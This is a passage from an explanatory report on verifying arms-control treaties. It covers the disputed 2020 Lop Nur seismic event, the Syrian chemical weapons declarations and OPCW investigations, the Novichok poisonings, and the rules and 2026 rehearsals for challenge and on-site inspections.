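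SWP makes a better point when it notes that China has rejected the charge without offering another explanation for the signal, and has not answered calls for more openness about its nuclear activities. If China knew the cause was a mining blast, it could publish the mine's records. But secrecy is normal at nuclear sites, and China may not know what caused such a small tremor either.

#### Satellite images and a second look at the data

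Rodgers and Bermudez found satellite photographs inconclusive in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in one of these tunnels without leaving a mark on the surface. Later pictures show new roads, tunnels and boreholes at Lop Nur, though SWP notes similar building at the American and Russian test sites.

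The geology is also in dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for muffling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang replies, in effect, that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock, where muffling works less well. Muffling by the full factor of 70 would require a thick salt deposit, and there is no public evidence that China has dug a cavity in one.

Kitov compared the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with those of 76 earlier events in the region. Such matching can lower the detection threshold by about a factor of ten. Kitov found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The standard bulletin had listed only one of the 30. The times of day and locations of most events suggested mining or other industry, and Kitov identified none as a nuclear test. The event listed in the bulletin, on 22 June, had a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considered too strong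 for the alleged test. It occurred at 10:38, more than an hour after the time Yeaw later gave.

Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test when he did this work, and no analyst had yet reviewed the 30 computer-generated matches. The method also finds only events that resemble an earlier one nearby, so it could have missed a test in a new tunnel. Kitov's catalogue of earlier events begins in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so it probably contains no nuclear explosion.

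The 30 events amount to ten a day. If that rate is typical, this area, which is slightly larger than France, has more than 3,000 small seismic events a year. Anyone who suspects a test on a particular date therefore has a fair chance of finding a faint signal to match. A match would be more convincing if American intelligence had identified the date and place from other evidence before anyone looked at the seismic record, but the United States has not made any such evidence public.

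According to Osugi, nobody has announced finding radioactive gas from the event. The accusation came more than five years later, when any xenon would already have decayed. Because the treaty is not in force, no on-site inspection or formal finding can settle the question. The public evidence is consistent with a muffled test, a small earthquake or an ordinary blast.

### Are tests this small worth hiding?

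Whether the monitoring network passes UNIDIR and VERTIC's test of military significance depends on how much a state can learn from the explosions the network would miss.

According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tonnes could help a state check a weapon's safety and develop simple, low-yield fission devices. With tests between 100 tonnes and a kilotonne, it could also pursue better implosion designs, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material from all sides, and confirm that some compact weapons work. An experiment that barely starts a chain reaction would provide less information, but it could still answer safety questions and improve the computer programs that simulate a weapon. A full test of a large thermonuclear warhead would be much larger than any of these and far above the network's threshold.

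Even modest data might be valuable to China, which conducted 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. SWP adds that China's instruments were comparatively crude. China is also expanding and modernising its arsenal, and American analysts think it may want warheads with yields below 10 kilotonnes. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest two less obvious explanations for a small test. Chinese scientists may have wanted to learn what a muffled explosion looks like so that they could detect other countries' tests, or a safety experiment may have gone wrong, as an American one did in 1957 when it produced an unexpected yield of 500 tonnes.

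In the deterrence condition, the gain *G* from one small test is probably limited, but so is the chance *p* of detection. A series of tests would teach the tester more but give monitors more chances to detect one. If China has tested repeatedly, as DiNanno alleges, monitors could compare later signals from the same place with the one from 2020, and a close match would be much stronger evidence than any single faint recording.

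### What counts as an explosion?

The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but does not define "explosion". The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a supercritical reaction, each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, so the reaction grows. The standard allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out. According to SWP, the United States has conducted 34 of these in Nevada since 1992, each releasing fission energy equal to about a tenth of a milligram of TNT.

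Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban in this way, but Rodgers and Bermudez argue that governments have never agreed on a definition and that the line between a subcritical and a self-sustaining reaction is hard to draw. This matters because two governments could look at the same experiment and honestly differ about whether it broke the treaty. There is also a very wide gap between what is illegal and what is detectable. A supercritical experiment with a yield of one kilogram would violate the American standard, yet its yield would be half a million times smaller than the network's threshold.

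Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) negotiate a common definition. If the United States insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under open monitoring to a return to secret and growing tests. Such an agreement would bring the legal limit close to what instruments can check. It would also legalise the experiments a state would most want for new low-yield weapons, and monitors would have to judge whether an explosion was just above or just below the limit. American and Soviet officials argued over similar judgements for much of the 1980s.

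### The quarrel over 150 kilotonnes

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotonnes. It took effect only in 1990, a delay that SWP attributes to allegations of cheating and mutual distrust. Each side carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Explosions of this size register around the world, so nobody doubted that the tests had happened. The dispute was over how to convert magnitude into yield. American analysts knew the conversion best for their own site in Nevada, where the hot mantle absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that lets the waves through more easily, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude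 there.

The difference is big enough to make a lawful test look like a violation. The Kazakhstan formula gives a magnitude of about 6.08 for a test of exactly 150 kilotonnes. The formula for Nevada is 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, and an analyst who used it for that Soviet test would calculate a yield of about 460 kilotonnes. Government analysts did correct for the difference in rock, but they disagreed with one another and with university seismologists about the size of the correction. Seismologists such as Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued that with a proper correction the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

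The two governments settled much of the technical argument by measuring explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada for an American test in August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for a Soviet test in September. They ran a cable down a hole close to each bomb. The shockwave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield without any assumptions about the rock thousands of kilometres away. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so analysts could match a measured yield with a magnitude at each site. The governments also exchanged data on earlier tests. In 1990 they signed a new protocol that allowed measurements at each other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. Better relations between Moscow and Washington had made the experiment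 possible, so this progress was not due to calibration alone.

### Talks and experiments in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss something similar, though on a smaller scale. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported confidential talks about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. A summary of the report by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva places the meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed the Chinese to answer the accusation, and the Chinese denied it. The two sides were discussing ways to reduce risks and new forms of verification, not an arms control agreement.

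In October CNN reported that the talks had covered reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The officials had also talked about opening test sites to each other, but only informally and without any agreement, according to the Shanghai news site 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026). Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, then denied that Beijing was discussing such visits at all (Фещук, *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты*, 2026). China and Russia had already turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada site.

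Meanwhile, the United States is trying to lower the threshold on its own. On 30 September 2026, NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, together with tracers that behave like the radioactive gases from a test (NNSA 2026). It will use the data from seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers to improve its models of muffled explosions. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 may explain why American officials now speak about the 2020 event with much more certainty. If so, analysts can get more information from old recordings as they learn what to look for, and a state that hides a test today has to consider whether later instruments and methods will expose it.

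However, Nevada can't substitute for Lop Nur, for the same reason it couldn't substitute for Semipalatinsk. A joint experiment at Lop Nur, even with chemical explosives, would give seismologists a signal of known size and location to compare with the 2020 recording. They could then estimate that event's location and size much more precisely, but they would still need radioactive traces or access to the tunnels to learn whether it was nuclear.

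## What did chemical weapons inspectors do when states lied?

Chemical weapons are easier to hide than nuclear tests, which shake the ground for thousands of kilometres, so the OPCW's inspectors start from what each state declares. In Syria they confirmed the destruction of everything the government had declared, but soon suspected that the declaration was incomplete. They were right, but they found the missing weapons only after rebels overthrew the government a decade later.

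### What inspectors check in an ordinary year

A state that declares chemical weapons must list their type, quantity and location. Inspectors visit the stores, compare the munitions with the list and seal them until destruction begins. Inspectors stay at a destruction plant while it is running, watch workers drain the munitions and burn or neutralise the contents, and take samples to confirm the contents. Eight states have declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and Russia and the United States declared more than 90% of that. The United States destroyed the last of its weapons in July 2023. With that, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025).

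Inspectors also visit civilian plants. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but is one step away from mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that the plastics industry uses in bulk. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records and equipment with the declaration, and look for signs that the plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice, and lower-risk plants get 120 hours.

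Roughly 5,000 plants are open to these visits, so the 200 inspections in 2025 covered about 4% of them. The OPCW visits riskier plants more often, so many ordinary plants wait decades for an inspection. In the earlier example, where a cheat stands to gain 10 or lose 30, the chance of punishment had to exceed 25% to deter cheating, far more than visits at this rate provide. The visits still make it awkward to produce weapons in a large commercial plant, because managers would have to falsify records and keep workers quiet without knowing which year the inspectors would come. A government that wants chemical weapons is more likely to make them at a site it has not declared.

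### Syria joins the convention

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives an estimate of 1,400 deaths. The United States prepared to bomb the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Russia, Assad's ally, helped negotiate an alternative, under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded on 14 September, and the Security Council made the plan binding two weeks later.

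Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025). It also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for nerve agents. Ships had carried the chemicals out of the country by June 2014, during the civil war. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals shipped abroad and of all 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

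This was a large amount of disarmament in under a year. The threat of air strikes had given Assad a strong reason to join the convention and hand over a substantial amount of his chemical weapons, but much less reason to hand over all of them, because no foreign government knew exactly how many he had.

### How inspectors discovered that the declaration was false

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's account was complete. The team interviewed scientists, read whatever documents Syria provided and took samples at declared sites, then checked whether the figures agreed. A state that imported enough raw material for 100 tonnes of an agent but declared 60 has to explain the other 40. It also has to explain why a swab from a laboratory wall contains a breakdown product of a nerve agent if the laboratory supposedly never handled any.

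Syria often gave answers that were hard to check. For example, it said it had converted about 2,000 aerial bombs designed for chemicals into conventional ones and used them in the war, which left inspectors with no bombs to count. In 2018, inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical in samples from a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, and for years afterwards Syria gave no explanation that they could accept.

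When the evidence became too strong, Syria usually amended its declaration. It had made 17 amendments by September 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), and 20 by October 2024, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation. One early amendment added a laboratory for ricin, a poison made from castor beans. Any single amendment might have corrected an honest mistake, especially since war had scattered records and staff, but 20 over a decade look more like the work of a government that admitted only what inspectors could already prove.

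The team raised 26 issues and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved what the OPCW called "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

Syria also obstructed the work in small ways that were hard to punish. In 2021 the OPCW proposed holding talks in Damascus in May. According to Al-Bab, Syria replied only in August, suggested October, and then refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over seven years. Syria had also moved, without permission, two gas cylinders that were evidence of an attack, and ignored questions about what was left of them. The team needed Syrian consent to visit, and no member state used its right to request a challenge inspection.

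### Who was responsible for the attacks?

Chemical attacks continued while the ships were removing the declared stock. Many used chlorine, which is on none of the three schedules and is lawful for uses such as disinfecting drinking water. Destroying Syria's declared stock therefore could not take away its ability to attack with chlorine.

The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014, but the mission could only establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify the culprits. It blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks.

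The investigators compared the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun with an ingredient that Syria had surrendered in 2014 and found the same unusual impurities in both. Whoever made the sarin had probably used an ingredient from the Syrian government's stock. The investigators could make this comparison only because Syria had earlier declared the ingredient.

On 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators delivered their conclusions on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. It vetoed two more extensions in November, and the mandate expired. Russian diplomats objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on samples other people had collected. This was a fair criticism of the method, but samples that the Syrian government itself supplied from the town also contained sarin.

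Governments that wanted the investigations to continue then turned to the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto and a two-thirds majority is enough. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to create the Investigation and Identification Team. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the convention gave the OPCW no such power. Supporters replied that the convention requires the conference to oversee compliance, and that this is difficult if nobody is allowed to identify who broke the rules.

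The new team could examine attacks in Syria only if the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and the earlier joint investigation had not already reported on the case. It passed its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors, and left any decision about the Syrian state to the OPCW's members.

Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on two days and chlorine on a hospital on a third. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. In 2023 the team reached a similar conclusion about the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people.

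### Syria loses its vote

The Executive Council responded to the Ltamenah report in July 2020. It reasoned that a state that had declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons could not have gone on using them. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, declare everything else it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Russia sat on the Council but could not block the decision. Syria did none of these. The Council had also ordered inspections inside Syria, but in May 2026 OPCW staff were still waiting for conditions safe enough to carry them out.

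In April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. Russia, China and Iran voted with Syria against the motion. Syria could no longer vote in the conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in either body. It remained a member and still had to meet all its obligations. The OPCW had never imposed this penalty before, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

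L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, and Assad's government behaved as if it were. The dispute over the visa came within months of the vote to suspend it. A government fighting for survival had little use for voting rights in The Hague, and a full confession would have exposed its officials to prosecution. In terms of the deterrence condition, Syria was penalized when caught, but the penalty *L* was too small to matter.

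Syria faced harsher consequences outside the OPCW. The United States bombed Syrian targets after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and again, with Britain and France, after the attack on Douma in 2018. The first strikes did not prevent the attack on Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after the second strikes, but by then Assad's forces had recaptured most of the towns they had been attacking, so it is hard to know how much the bombing contributed.

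### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa took Damascus in December 2024. Within days, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. The bombing may also have destroyed evidence. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began work there in March.

Besides the 26 locations that Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. War in the region forced the inspectors to leave in March 2026, which stopped their work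 for several weeks.

In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites in northern and central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type that had hit Ghouta. UN Press' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons* records that the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Syria's representative stressed that Syrian experts had played a leading part in finding the munitions. Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame, and called for a careful and depoliticised examination of the finds.

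Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to include the new finds. In August, OPCW inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The bombs were in the category for unfilled munitions and equipment, so they contained no agent. Syria also declared another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. By then its authorities were holding 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, including senior officers and officials.

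#### Restoring Syria's rights early

Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights only after completing all three measures the Council had demanded. It has not completed them. In November 2025 the conference allowed the Council to restore the rights anyway, "taking into account any progress made", and specified that the decision set no precedent. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored them by consensus, on a proposal by Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. Abdulghany points out that 19 of the 26 issues were still open ten days earlier.

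The case for leniency is strong. The people who had hidden the weapons were no longer in power, and the new government was opening sites and records. Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts a completely accurate declaration is possible, so keeping the penalty until every question was answered might have meant keeping it forever. But the Council dropped a condition it could have kept as leverage, and members will have to vote again to restore it if the new government becomes less helpful.

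Syria's cooperation had continued into the autumn. On 24 November 2026, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's help in destroying the old weapons, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

### What inspectors already knew

The discovery confirmed what the OPCW's staff had been telling members since 2014, as the Director-General pointed out in May 2026 (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). Before Assad fell, inspectors knew that the declaration was inaccurate, that undeclared agents had left traces at several sites, and that someone with access to the government's ingredients had made sarin in 2017. They did not know how many munitions remained or where they were. To find out, they needed the documents, the former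 experts and a government willing to take them to the sites.

Gaps in a state's weapons accounts can result from hidden weapons or from poor records. In Iraq in early 2003, UN inspectors could not account for about 6,500 chemical bombs, and American and British leaders treated such gaps as evidence of a secret arsenal. After the invasion, American investigators found old leftover munitions but no stockpile. Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction. In Syria, similar gaps did point to hidden weapons. An auditor who sees only the accounts may be unable to tell the two cases apart, which is one reason governments hesitate to act on such evidence alone.

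For Syria, however, members had better evidence than accounts. From 2017 they had victims, samples and an official investigation that named the government. The OPCW could show that Syria had broken its promise without finding the hidden stock. But it could not make Assad stop, and Russia's veto blocked the strongest option available, a binding penalty from the Security Council.

It is still uncertain how much remains hidden. The 42 bombs destroyed in August are about 2% of the 2,000 that Syria said it had converted. The others may really have gone to the air force as ordinary bombs, or they may be at sites inspectors have yet to visit. France's representative told the Security Council that the discovery was "only just beginning to reveal the extent of the programme".

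### Russia and the Novichok poisonings

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock of chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia on a bench in Salisbury, England. Someone had smeared his front door handle with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison.

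Britain asked the OPCW for help. Its inspectors took blood and environmental samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found it very pure. The OPCW did not name a culprit, because Britain had asked it only to identify the chemical. British prosecutors later charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the attack. Russia denies involvement.

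The OPCW's certificate was accurate, but it covered only the chemical weapons Russia had declared. Inspectors had confirmed that those were destroyed, and Russia had never declared any Novichok. The Novichok used in Salisbury fitted into a perfume bottle, an amount far too small for a routine inspection to find. The convention also lets a state hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, for purposes such as testing gas masks. States do not have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for medical or other research.

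The Novichok agents were not on any of the convention's schedules in 2018. Members added several to Schedule 1 in November 2019. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and received treatment in Berlin. At Germany's request, the OPCW tested his blood and urine and found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. A chemist can alter a molecule faster than the convention's 193 members can amend the list. Using the agent as a poison was still illegal, because the convention's ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

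In 2021, 45 states used the convention's consultation procedure to question Russia about the poisoning. Russia answered with questions of its own and denied having a Novichok programme. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that tests on samples from his body had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American dart frogs. Russia rejected that accusation too.

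#### Toxic agents in Ukraine

Ukraine has reported thousands of Russian attacks with toxic chemicals since the full-scale invasion of 2022, mostly with tear gas that soldiers drop from drones or fire in grenades to drive defenders out of trenches. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. In each of three reports published between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas that the convention forbids in warfare.

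These reports identified what was in the samples but not who had used it. Ukraine had asked for technical assistance, and the team that identifies attackers in Syria has no general mandate to do the same elsewhere. But the 2018 decision lets OPCW experts help a state identify who was responsible for an attack on its territory, if the state asks.

Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. It has sent the OPCW about 40 notes in three years, and its ambassador hopes that OPCW experts will visit Russia in 2027, according to *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state agency. These notes are accusations by one side in a war, but a visit would still be useful because inspectors who take samples on both sides are harder to dismiss as partisan.

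#### Russia's seat on the Executive Council

No OPCW body has made a formal finding against Russia, but other members have kept it off the Executive Council since it lost its seat in the November 2023 election. On 24 November 2026, Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth year running. It received 46 votes, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The Russian ambassador complained that states with shared military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council's seats, Sputnik reported.

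Members may vote against a candidate for any reason, including its conduct in a war. Losing an election is not a penalty under the convention, so it requires no investigation or proof. Exclusion is therefore easy to impose, but Russia has no clear way to earn the seat back. Russia can still vote in the annual conference, and it has not changed its account of Salisbury, Navalny or Ukraine.

### Destroyed stocks and hidden ones

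Measured by tonnage, the inspection regime has a strong record. Inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, of which Syria's declared chemicals made up less than 2%. Even in Syria, where the government lied throughout, the 1,300 tonnes that left the country probably mattered more than what Assad kept. Islamic State fighters overran several Syrian military bases in 2014, and they might have captured ingredients for nerve agents if those chemicals had still been in the country.

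The OPCW has a much weaker record of exposing what a government is determined to hide. Libya joined the convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Inspectors visited the declared stock but did not discover that Muammar Gaddafi had kept more. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new government declared a further stock of mustard agent, along with artillery shells to deliver it. In both Libya and Syria, inspectors saw the hidden weapons only after the government that hid them was gone, though in Syria they had warned for ten years that something was missing. They had given no such public warning about Libya.

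## Why are inspections on suspicion so rarely carried out?

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have requested a challenge inspection to look for Syria's hidden weapons before Assad fell. No member has publicly requested one anywhere since the convention took effect in 1997. The test-ban treaty contains a similar right, but nobody can use it until the treaty enters into force.

### Who can stop an inspection?

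Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member sends its request for an inspection, and the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General must tell the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

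Under the test-ban treaty, according to the text published by the CTBTO, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of the request. Before the vote, the accused state has 72 hours to explain the suspicious event. The threshold of 30 was a compromise with China, which had wanted a two-thirds majority.

An abstention therefore helps the accuser under the chemical convention and the accused under the test-ban treaty. If a third of each council supported an inspection, a third opposed it and a third abstained, the chemical inspection would go ahead but the test-ban inspection would not. The test-ban default changes once inspectors are in the country. They report on their progress within 25 days of the vote to approve the inspection, and can then continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them.

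| | Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | On-site inspection for a nuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Since 1997 | Only after nine more named states ratify |
| Council vote | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to start it |
| Arrival | At least 12 hours after the accused learns of the request | Within six days of the request |
| Area | A site that the accuser names | Up to 1,000 square kilometres, and no more than 50 km across |
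| Time on site | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 60 days, plus up to 70 more with council approval |
| Team | Chosen by the Director-General | At most 40 people except during drilling, none from the accusing or accused state |
| Cost of an abusive request | The accuser may have to pay for the inspection | The accuser may have to pay, and may lose its right to request inspections or sit on the council |

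### What can the host keep hidden?

A nuclear inspection covers a much larger area because seismologists can rarely say exactly where a faint signal came from. Even an area of 1,000 square kilometres may be too small. The two tremors behind the American accusation against China have estimated locations about 59 km apart, so one inspection area could not cover both.

Inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods. In the first 25 days they can fly over the area, photograph it, measure radiation, take samples of soil, water and gas, and listen for the small aftershocks that follow an underground explosion. Later they can use radar, magnetic measurements and artificial seismic waves to look for cavities and crushed rock. Drilling into the suspected site for radioactive debris requires a separate majority vote of the council.

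Managed access lets the host cover equipment and limit radiation measurements to what is relevant to a nuclear test. The host can also close off up to 50 square kilometres, or 5% of the largest permitted inspection area, in pieces of no more than 4 square kilometres each. It has the final say on access and can keep inspectors out of most buildings for the first 25 days. A cheat could therefore close off the ground above a secret test. But a square piece of the maximum size is only 2 km wide, and inspectors can place instruments along its edge, where they might still record aftershocks or detect gas escaping through cracks. If inspectors can show that they need to go inside, the host must admit a few of them to do specific tasks, on terms the two sides negotiate.

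At a chemical site, the first argument would probably be about the boundary of the area to be inspected. The host can reject the accuser's boundary and propose its own within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival. If the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary becomes final, Greengarden writes in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Greengarden expects a guilty host to propose a smaller area, but the convention's verification annex requires the host's boundary to enclose everything the accuser asked for. A host would gain more by drawing the boundary too wide, because inspectors would then have more buildings to search in the 84 hours they are allowed.

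The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Together with the minimum notice of 12 hours, this could give a cheat five days to clean up, although the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site during the later part of that time. Five days might be enough to empty a small laboratory, but removing all traces from a production plant would be much harder.

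### The 2026 rehearsal in Namibia

CTBTO quotes Floyd as saying that the final confirmation of a nuclear test has to come from evidence on the ground. No real inspection is possible yet, so the organisation holds practice inspections. Its third large exercise took place in Namibia's Erongo Region in October and November 2026, following those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. About 250 people took part, including external evaluators, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

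The organisers invented a suspected test, generated artificial data and planted physical evidence for the inspectors to find. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that some participants played the inspectors, while others played officials of the inspected state or of the states that had accused it. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the search area was about 900 square kilometres and that the exercise cost N$150 million, roughly 9 million US dollars. The area included a large uranium mine, and Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) notes that some of the soil is naturally rich in uranium, so inspectors have to distinguish natural radiation from the traces of a bomb.

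*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a planning poster by two of the organisation's staff, Summers and Bramnik, shows how much the equipment has improved. Inspectors did not test for radioactive xenon in the 2008 exercise, but the poster lists this as fully available for 2026. Argon-37, another radioactive gas, forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock, and it is valuable to a team that arrives late because it lasts several times longer than xenon-133. The planners expected to send argon samples to a laboratory because the field equipment was still in development. Inspectors have had the least practice with drilling, the method most likely to produce conclusive proof. Neither earlier exercise included it, and the 2026 plan lists it only as a concept.

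The exercise tested whether 250 people could work together in a desert for weeks, which no computer simulation could have done. It tested speed less well, because the organisers had months to bring in about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air. A real team would have to arrive within six days of the request, which is too soon for most cargo ships. Namibia also wanted the inspectors to come, so although participants could practise arguing with a reluctant host, they could not find out whether a nuclear power would open its test site to them.

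### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

In a 2020 article, Greengarden urged the United States and its allies to request the first-ever challenge inspection. No request has become public since, and a completed inspection would be hard to keep secret because the final report goes to every member.

Sudan is the latest case in which members could request an inspection on suspicion. The Washington Post has reported evidence that the Sudanese authorities secretly stockpiled chlorine as a weapon, tested chlorine bombs and drew up a list of targets. According to Sputnik, the OPCW's Director-General told the annual conference on 23 November 2026 that some members had asked for clarification under Article IX. The accused state must reply to such a request within ten days but does not have to admit inspectors. The Director-General also said that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help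 with an investigation, and asked members to share what they knew.

#### Protecting intelligence sources

In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, but it never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American weapons expert whom Greengarden cites, suggested that Washington may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources. An accuser has to explain its suspicion and, if possible, give the site's coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 metres of latitude). The accused could then work out which building a spy had described. But the United States would also not have asked for an inspection if its evidence was too weak to identify a building, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

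Protecting intelligence sources was a much weaker reason not to request an inspection in Syria in April 2018. A week after the chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one of them, the research centre at Barzah, so they were willing to reveal which buildings they suspected. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why governments with such specific intelligence had not requested an inspection. Greengarden adds that victims' videos had already provided plenty of public evidence. But the videos showed the effects of the attacks, and inspectors would also have needed to know where the weapons were.

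#### Retaliation and powerful friends

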